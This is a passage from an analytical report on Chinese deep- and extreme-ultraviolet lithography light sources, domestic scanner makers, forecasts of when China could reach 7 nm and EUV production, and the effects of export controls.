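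The evidence for an immersion-grade laser is weaker. According to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money, relayed by TrendForce, SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation in 2026 and used a high-energy laser from RSLaser. The post doesn't give the laser's power or pulse rate. However, the Financial Times found that some prototype scanners from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up that SMEE supports, still relied on foreign light sources. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) adds that China's new immersion scanners contain critical parts from Japan, without identifying them. If the laser is one of those parts, it almost certainly comes from Gigaphoton, the only Japanese company that makes them. RSLaser probably does have an immersion laser in trials, but Chinese scanner makers don't yet seem willing to rely on it alone.

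RSLaser has also been working on a different problem from the one a parts cut-off would create. It builds complete lasers for Chinese scanners, while the factories would need enough replacement chambers to keep their Cymer and Gigaphoton lasers running for trillions of pulses. RSLaser could copy those chambers or fit its own lasers to ASML's scanners, but there is no public evidence that it has done either.

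None of these accounts mentions whether RSLaser is among the Chinese toolmakers on the American Entity List. Even if it is, the gap in allied rules that McGuire described would apparently let Japanese component makers keep supplying it.

### A solid-state laser at 193 nm

The Academy has also made 193 nm light without an excimer laser. In a published 2025 experiment, summarised in AIRCAS's *Breakthrough in Deep Ultraviolet Laser Technology*, researchers split the beam of a 1,030 nm infrared laser in two. They quadrupled the frequency of one part to produce 1.2 W at 258 nm, and used the other to power a device that produced 0.7 W at 1,553 nm.

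The two beams then met in crystals of lithium triborate, which can merge two photons into one that carries the energy of both. The first crystal merged a 258 nm photon with a 1,553 nm photon to make light at 221 nm. The second added another 1,553 nm photon. Photon energy is proportional to one over the wavelength, so the result follows from

1/258 + 1/1553 + 1/1553 ≈ 1/193.6

The output was 70 mW at 6,000 pulses a second, or about 12 microjoules a pulse. A 100 W excimer laser is about 1,400 times as powerful. Scaling up would be difficult because only about 4% of the light entering the crystals came out at 193 nm. At that efficiency, producing 100 W would require about 2.7 kW of input light.

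The beam's linewidth is very narrow, however, at less than 880 MHz (about 0.11 pm), so it could seed an excimer laser, as AIRCAS itself suggests. A solid-state laser could replace the first chamber of today's two-chamber lasers, leaving one fewer chamber to wear out. The second chamber would still have to amplify the pulse nearly a thousandfold to reach 10 mJ, so China would still need durable excimer chambers.

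### Langdao Silex's EUV prototype

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company, grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports. The company showed its light source at an industry fair in Shanghai in October 2026. The source uses laser-produced plasma, as ASML's does.

The performance figures are company specifications. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) takes them from Langdao's product page for the FlintNano LPP-OXXO, which lists a 1,000 W drive laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous running. EconoTimes could not confirm that this model was the one on display. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) adds a conversion efficiency above 2% and a plasma stability of 3%.

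Two other widely repeated claims come from staff at the company's stand, who told Shangguan News that 90% of the system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away. 华尔街见闻 reprinted the report as *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. The staff also said the prototype could be used for exposure tests.

Where Langdao measured the 15 W matters a great deal. Conversion efficiency refers to light at the plasma, and by convention counts only what goes into half of the surrounding sphere. The usual commercial figure, power at intermediate focus, can be far lower. An EUV Litho specification sheet (2021) describes a small source with a 100 W laser and 2% efficiency, which gives 2 W at the plasma, but only 8.5 mW reaches the narrow cone that the smaller version of the source collects. A lithography collector gathers a far wider cone and loses much less.

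Langdao's product page does not give the measuring point, according to EconoTimes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, did not know it either. The company's own numbers suggest that it was the plasma:

- At 2% efficiency, a 1,000 W laser produces 20 W of EUV light.
- If a collector caught all of that light and reflected 68% of it, as the mirrors in a scanner do, 13.6 W would reach intermediate focus. This is already less than 15 W.
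- If half of the light reached intermediate focus, an output of 15 W there would require 30 W at the plasma, or an efficiency of 3%.

Langdao's machine probably makes a little over 15 W at the plasma and would deliver half of that or less to a scanner. The 15 W could instead be the power at intermediate focus, since Langdao advertises an efficiency "above 2%" and the true value could be high enough. But a company with 3% efficiency would probably say so.

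Even on the generous reading, the source produces only 15 W, about 1/17 the power of the 250 W sources of 2018 and about 1/40 that of ASML's 600 W models. EconoTimes notes that 250 W supported 125 wafers an hour, so 15 W would allow seven or eight. That may be enough for exposure tests, but it is too few to run a factory.

Closing the gap would take a much more powerful drive laser, better conversion or both. At 2% efficiency, 250 W of EUV light needs 12.5 kW of drive power before any collection losses. The table shows the higher drive power needed if half of the light is lost on the way to intermediate focus, which is probably an optimistic assumption. The last column uses 3.42%, the efficiency a Shanghai laboratory has reached in an experiment described below.

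| EUV power at intermediate focus | Drive power at 2%, no losses | Drive power at 2%, half lost | Drive power at 3.42%, half lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 W | 12.5 kW | 25 kW | 14.6 kW |
| 500 W | 25 kW | 50 kW | 29 kW |
| 1,000 W | 50 kW | 100 kW | 58 kW |

*High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* reports that Gigaphoton and Mitsubishi Electric built a carbon dioxide drive laser of more than 25 kW, so lasers of this size are possible. But more drive power sends more tin toward the collector, which shortens the collector's life.

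The 100-hour run provides little evidence about that problem. At the rate of wear that ASML's sources had reached by 2020, a collector would lose less than 2% of its reflectivity in 100 hours. A factory needs the source to run for months while keeping the dose under control. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main engineering obstacles.

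The claim of 90% domestic parts is also hard to interpret. It might refer to the number of parts or to their cost, and the remaining tenth could include the hardest ones to replace. The China Project reported that China's patent office found in 2022 that the country still lacked several technologies for a commercial EUV source, including collectors and amplifiers. Wang Dong (王动) (2026) describes a much fuller supply chain in *厚度决定速度* ("Thickness determines speed"), with collectors and mirror coatings from the Academy's optics institute in Changchun and vacuum systems and pumps from Chinese firms.

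This supply chain is the best reason to take Langdao seriously. Wang notes that China's etching industry needed twenty years to reach advanced memory chips, and attributes Langdao's two-year start to parts that other companies had already developed. Langdao could also copy an approach that ASML had proved, while ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Yet even with Trumpf and Zeiss as suppliers, ASML took six years to get from 11 W in the field to a stable 250 W. To reach mass production within three to five years, Langdao would have to make similar progress in less time, probably from a lower starting point.

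Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn thinks the announcement may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon, of Seoul National University, adds that state-backed projects need results to show their funders. These motives are plausible, but they aren't evidence of how good the source is.

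Langdao may find buyers sooner among makers of inspection equipment, which needs a small, bright source more than a powerful one. 凤凰网's *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026) lists it among five Chinese companies targeting that market. Brightness measures how much light comes from each square millimetre of plasma in a given direction. HardverFokusz.hu gives Langdao's as 100 W/(mm²·sr), but the small source in EUV Litho's specification sheet reached 90 with a tenth of the drive power, so Langdao also lags in brightness relative to drive power. It is also developing a higher-power model, the FlintMicro-LPP, which HardverFokusz.hu reports is past the proof-of-concept stage.

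### The prototype in Shenzhen

A secret government project had produced EUV light before Langdao's display. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had assembled a prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML systems. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but the sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The machine is in a tightly controlled laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Li's *China's EUV prototype forces a rethink of the AI chip order*.

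Summaries of the Reuters story differ on how much the project had achieved. TrendForce describes a prototype of the whole machine, while Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes a prototype light source and calls generating EUV light reliably a difficult first step. No output power, efficiency or running time appears to be public, so the source cannot be compared with those of Langdao or ASML. The old ASML parts are another reason for caution, because salvaged components can be enough for one laboratory machine but not for a factory programme, which needs a steady supply. In July 2026 the project was still at the prototype stage.

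### Other routes to EUV light

Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher, leads a group at the Academy's Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that wants to replace the carbon dioxide drive laser. Solid-state lasers with a wavelength of about 1 micrometre are smaller than carbon dioxide lasers and turn more of their electricity into light, which matters because the commercial drive laser draws over a megawatt. *1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究* (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which such a laser, fired at solid tin, reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. Efficiency depended strongly on the laser's intensity and was highest at 82 billion watts per square centimetre.

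This is better than the 2% that Langdao specifies. At the measured efficiency, 250 W of EUV light would need 7.3 kW of drive power before collection losses. But the experiment measured only how well laser light turns into EUV light, and did not test how much EUV light a machine can deliver over weeks. A solid target is also much easier to hit than a stream of droplets. Lin has founded Huaxin Jiguang (华芯极光), which works on producing and controlling those droplets. 凤凰网 lists it and Langdao among the firms developing sources for inspection.

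Another route, laser-induced discharge plasma, uses an electrical discharge to do most of the heating. A laser vaporises tin between two electrodes, and a high voltage turns the vapour into plasma. This method needs no huge drive laser, but heat and corrosion damage the electrodes. TrendForce recounts a rumour from March 2025, based on images posted on X, that Huawei was testing such a system from a developer in Harbin. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismisses it as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. The Belgian research centre imec received an EUV scanner with a discharge source in 2011, but ASML chose laser-produced plasma for its commercial machines because it offered far more power.

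Tsinghua University's proposal is the most ambitious, because it would replace the tin plasma with a particle accelerator. The method, called steady-state microbunching, uses a laser to gather electrons circulating in a ring into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the desired light. The electrons in a bunch then radiate in phase, and the power rises with the square of their number. Tsinghua researchers and German colleagues demonstrated the bunching mechanism at a storage ring in Berlin in 2021, using a 1,064 nm laser, but did not produce EUV light. According to a forum discussion, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Tsinghua is leading the construction of a national facility based on the idea. Such a source could avoid tin debris, though 凤凰网 considers accelerators too large for a production line. A chip factory would probably have to be designed around the accelerator.

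## How long the controls could hold

A light source is one part of a scanner, and China's most advanced chip factories still import the whole machine. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV scanners. SMIC makes 7 nm chips on them by multipatterning, with low and uneven yields. According to TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, Chinese chipmakers bought most of these scanners either before the controls took effect or second-hand from other countries.

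China has a large fleet of DUV machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts China's imports at about 180 between 2021 and 2024. China took 70% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security's commentary *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). ASML ships about 130 a year, so that share is about 90 machines, which is consistent with McGuire's testimony. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

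*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in American Affairs, estimates that SMIC has enough of these scanners to process 70,000 advanced wafers a month, and that China's total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. It puts the upper limit on production at three million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. But at that capacity China would process 100,000 wafers every month, enough for 36 million good dies a year. The three million figure makes sense only if phones and other products use most of the wafers, and the article acknowledges that the number could be much higher.

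The controls have not stopped China from making 7 nm chips. They still limit how quickly it can add capacity, and they deny it EUV, which chipmakers elsewhere use at 5 nm and below. Both limits could last until China builds its own scanners.

### SMEE and Yuliangsheng

SMEE began work on a dry ArF scanner in 2002 under a state research programme. That effort fell short, and the government started again in 2008 with the 02 Special Project. SMEE sold a KrF scanner in the early 2010s, earned about $50 million from it and dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype of its 90 nm ArF scanner, the SSA600, in 2011, but the AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of it since.

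SMEE, by contrast, has claimed since May 2025 to be mass-producing the 90 nm scanner, according to TrendForce. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) reports that SMEE staff claimed "double-digit" annual sales growth at a trade fair in March 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that by November the company was claiming that more than 90% of the key components in its scanners for chip factories were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production.

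Little evidence from customers supports these claims. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive recalls a client whose SMEE scanner had been in the factory for a year and "still doesn't work properly". A government contract from December 2025 is probably a better guide to what SMEE can reliably deliver. The government agreed to pay about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm.

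Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, seems to be further along. Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier are helping it, and SMIC was testing its 28 nm immersion scanner by September 2025. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a state-owned company called Shanghai Aishengna has since absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It reportedly planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong.

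A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. In September the Financial Times gave a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but attributed them to Yuliangsheng. The larger number may include earlier prototypes or be a new target. TNW notes that nobody has confirmed either account of which company is building which machines.

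The production reports are credible, but they don't show that the scanners work well. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. TrendForce reports that chipmakers are trying it on simpler chips, while SMIC and others still use ASML's machines for production.

### What else a scanner needs

China lags in projection lenses as well as light sources. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry sources think the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. That might supply a few prototypes, but hardly 20 machines a year. In 2023 a Huawei-backed fund paid about $15 million for 37% of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is trying to make replacement lenses. By comparison, Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest EUV scanner took over ten million working hours.

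The stage, which moves the wafer under the lens, must line up each exposure with the ones before it. The remaining error, called overlay, is especially important in multipatterning. Suppose an immersion scanner prints 19 nm lines with their centers 76 nm apart, then prints a second set halfway between them, leaving 19 nm gaps. An error of 2.5 nm, the overlay of ASML's best immersion scanners, would shrink every other gap to 16.5 nm, and an error of 15 nm would shrink those gaps to 4 nm.

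SMEE's government contract specifies an overlay of 15 nm for the KrF scanner. That machine prints coarser layers, so it doesn't need to do much better. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, nobody has published overlay or throughput figures for the new immersion scanner. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the scanner could make 7 nm chips at a reasonable yield.

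The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for KrF and ArF photoresists and have barely begun research on resists for EUV. Even a completely Chinese scanner would therefore still depend on imported photoresist, which Japan could withhold.

Even a good scanner needs long trials in a working factory. When a wafer fails, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or one of hundreds of other steps caused it, which takes close cooperation between toolmaker and chipmaker. TSMC's head of EUV called his company and ASML "one team". Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to work with domestic toolmakers, because an unproven scanner ruins wafers that an ASML machine would have printed correctly. This may be changing. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese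 firms. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT had continued trials of domestic tools despite significant yield losses. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura said chipmakers pass on data from their foreign machines to help Chinese suppliers tune theirs.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate released the most detailed forecast in June 2026. It covers when Chinese scanners will be in large-scale commercial use, a much harder test than building a prototype or making a few working chips. It uses ASML's history in two ways.

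One method works at the level of the whole industry. It takes the time that the global industry needed to get from its first efforts to commercial production, and adds it to the year when China began. The other looks at individual products. It matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine, then adds the time ASML took from there. For immersion DUV, the forecast matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML began shipping the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC started commercial 7 nm production in 2018. This gives two dates:

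2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033

2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

The table gives the results of both methods.

| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting point | Years added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Industry | 2002 (SMEE's founding) or 2011 (its first KrF scanner) | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Product | 2025 prototype | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
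| EUV for 5 nm | Industry | 2015 (national plan) or 2021 (serious work begins) | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Product | 2025 prototype | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

The two methods agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both rest on the history of one company and its customers. Each year of error in the product method's choice of 2007 also moves its result by a year. Analysts at the bank UBS judged in September 2026 that Chinese lithography was roughly where ASML stood in 2004, which would give 2037 to 2040. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner to the NXT:1950i, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2008, and that would give 2032 to 2035.

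A more serious problem is that the intervals include more than the time needed to develop a scanner. In 2007 chipmakers still had several generations of chip to get through before 7 nm, and ASML had no reason to perfect a machine for it. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on imported scanners, so a Chinese scanner would enter a factory where the other steps work. This is a good reason to favour the early end of the DUV range. It applies less to EUV, where China would have to develop the scanner and the manufacturing process together.

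China also has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked and can skip those that failed, such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried before tin. It has hacked ASML several times and hired its former staff. Sources in the Shenzhen EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML engineers, and a team of about 100 recent graduates there takes components apart to copy them. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its stated targets.

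AI is the hardest of these factors to estimate. It could write much of a scanner's software, improve simulations and help engineers learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project mentions these possibilities but does not include them in its dates. Some tests would still be slow. Proving that a laser chamber can match Gigaphoton's best takes more than six months of continuous firing. Better software cannot shorten that, but it could reduce the number of designs that need testing.

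*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the forecast with production reports that came out a month later. But the forecast's earliest date for DUV is 2032, not the mid-2030s, and a first batch of five machines for testing is far from large-scale commercial use. The forecast had also taken account of Yuliangsheng's plan to begin mass production in 2027, and the July reports suggest that China is perhaps a year ahead of that plan.

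Patel is more optimistic about China. Asked whether it would have fully domestic DUV by 2030, he said "for sure", and he guessed that it might make around 100 such machines a year, though he called this "a shot in the dark". He expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, but not many of them. He says ASML took another five to seven years to go from working EUV machines to mass production. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's dates. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on DUV, and part of that difference may be a matter of definition, since a fully domestic scanner could be in use at 28 nm years before it is good enough for 7 nm.

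Other estimates are vaguer. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but catching up could take more or less time than that. CSET estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade for EUV, which would mean 2031 at the earliest.

Chinese targets have tended to be too optimistic. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90 nm scanners before 2020. More recently, a group of leading Chinese academics and chip executives proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, and these included only the trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm production line. Volume production by 2030 is therefore unlikely.

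On this evidence, Chinese immersion scanners will probably be useful at 28 nm before 2030 and could reach volume production at 7 nm in the early 2030s. EUV production at scale looks unlikely before 2035, unless AI greatly speeds up the engineering. How much this delay matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. Patel thinks that America will pull further ahead if its spending on data centres pays off soon, but that China could overtake it in chipmaking if progress is slow.

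### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls bring forward the date when China no longer needs foreign equipment, and CSIS's warning in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* implies the same. *Innovation under Pressure* goes further and concludes that the chokepoint strategy has failed. It argues that Chinese chipmakers had preferred foreign tools because they had to compete on quality, and that the American controls of October 2022 "added rocket fuel" to domestic toolmakers' efforts to win them as customers. It predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China.

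Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes the claim that the controls spurred China to develop its own tools. China's 2015 roadmap set targets for domestic scanners three years before the first major American chip controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, and slightly more slowly in the later years. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States had no controls, partly because solar equipment is much easier to make.

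CSIS accepts that the controls made the government and companies keener to buy Chinese. The chipmaker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American technology in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. CSIS attributes this to fear of future controls. That partly supports the critics, because the threat of controls comes from the same policy.

Newer figures also support the critics. CSIS put Chinese firms' share of the equipment bought in China in 2023 at 9.6% by value, or 15% by another estimate. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that their share of installed tools reached about 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. The measures may differ, but such a large rise in one year suggests that substitution sped up after CSIS collected its data.

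In lithography, Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share at only 18%, mostly in machines for packaging and older chips, compared with over 40% in etching and in thin-film deposition. Controls seem to help Chinese suppliers most when their products are already nearly good enough. Their lithography machines weren't, and Chinese chipmakers could still buy ASML scanners.

A complete ban on DUV scanners would remove that alternative. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thinks chipmakers would then work more closely with Chinese scanner makers, whose abilities could improve "much faster than expected". CNAS replies that China has wanted self-sufficiency for over a decade, so new restrictions won't change its aims. It adds that ending maintenance would force China to divide its few expert lithography engineers between repairing old scanners and developing new ones.

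Both arguments apply to light sources. If Gigaphoton and Cymer stopped selling to China, RSLaser would gain a captive market and far more data from working factories. But Chinese scanner makers would lose foreign parts they still need. According to Tom's Hardware, delays at Japanese suppliers are why China could make only about five immersion scanners in 2026. A ban on components would slow Chinese scanner production at first, and probably speed up the development of Chinese lasers later. The ban's value to the United States would depend heavily on how long that second effect took to arrive.

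### What a Chinese source would change

A compatible Chinese laser or set of chambers could affect the supply of AI chips soonest by keeping imported scanners running. Each laser has two chambers. If chambers last about 13 months, as in the estimate for a parts cut-off, the 180 scanners imported between 2021 and 2024 would need about 330 replacement chambers a year. If Chinese chambers lasted only as long as the shorter-lived chamber in Gigaphoton's 2006 model, the scanners would need about 1,700 a year.

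That would be expensive but tolerable for factories making valuable chips. It would preserve China's current output of AI chips but not increase it, and would solve only the laser problem. CNAS expects the scanners to degrade significantly within a year if ASML stops maintaining them. Chinese factories are already preparing for this by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

Domestic DUV scanners would let China expand, but they need a domestic laser even more than imported machines do, because Japan could otherwise halt their production. China would not need many of these scanners. The 25 planned for 2026 and 2027 could process 600,000 wafers a year if each reached the estimated maximum for ASML's scanners, about 24,000. At a quarter of that rate, they would still process 150,000, slightly more than the 133,000 that Huawei's reported 2026 target might require.

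This assumes that the Chinese scanners could print 7 nm layers with the same yield as ASML's, which they probably can't do yet. If they could, memory would become the tighter limit, because extra AI processors are of little use without enough high-bandwidth memory. *Innovation under Pressure* identifies CXMT as the only Chinese company with a clear path to making this memory in meaningful quantities, and mostly in older versions.

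A domestic EUV source would matter most for chip quality. It would greatly reduce multipatterning, which would raise yields and make large-scale production below 7 nm practical. A scanner with a source at Langdao's 15 W would be far too slow for this, and it would also need mirrors and resists that China does not yet make to the required standard.

Huawei hopes to manage without EUV. In May 2026 it announced a way to fit more transistors on a chip, aiming to match 1.4 nm technology. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that mass-producing such chips would overturn the industry's view that volume production at 5 nm and below needs EUV. Huawei has not yet shown that it can make them in volume. Meanwhile, China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity, but CNAS considers that a lesser problem for a country that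 is adding energy sources ten times faster than the United States.
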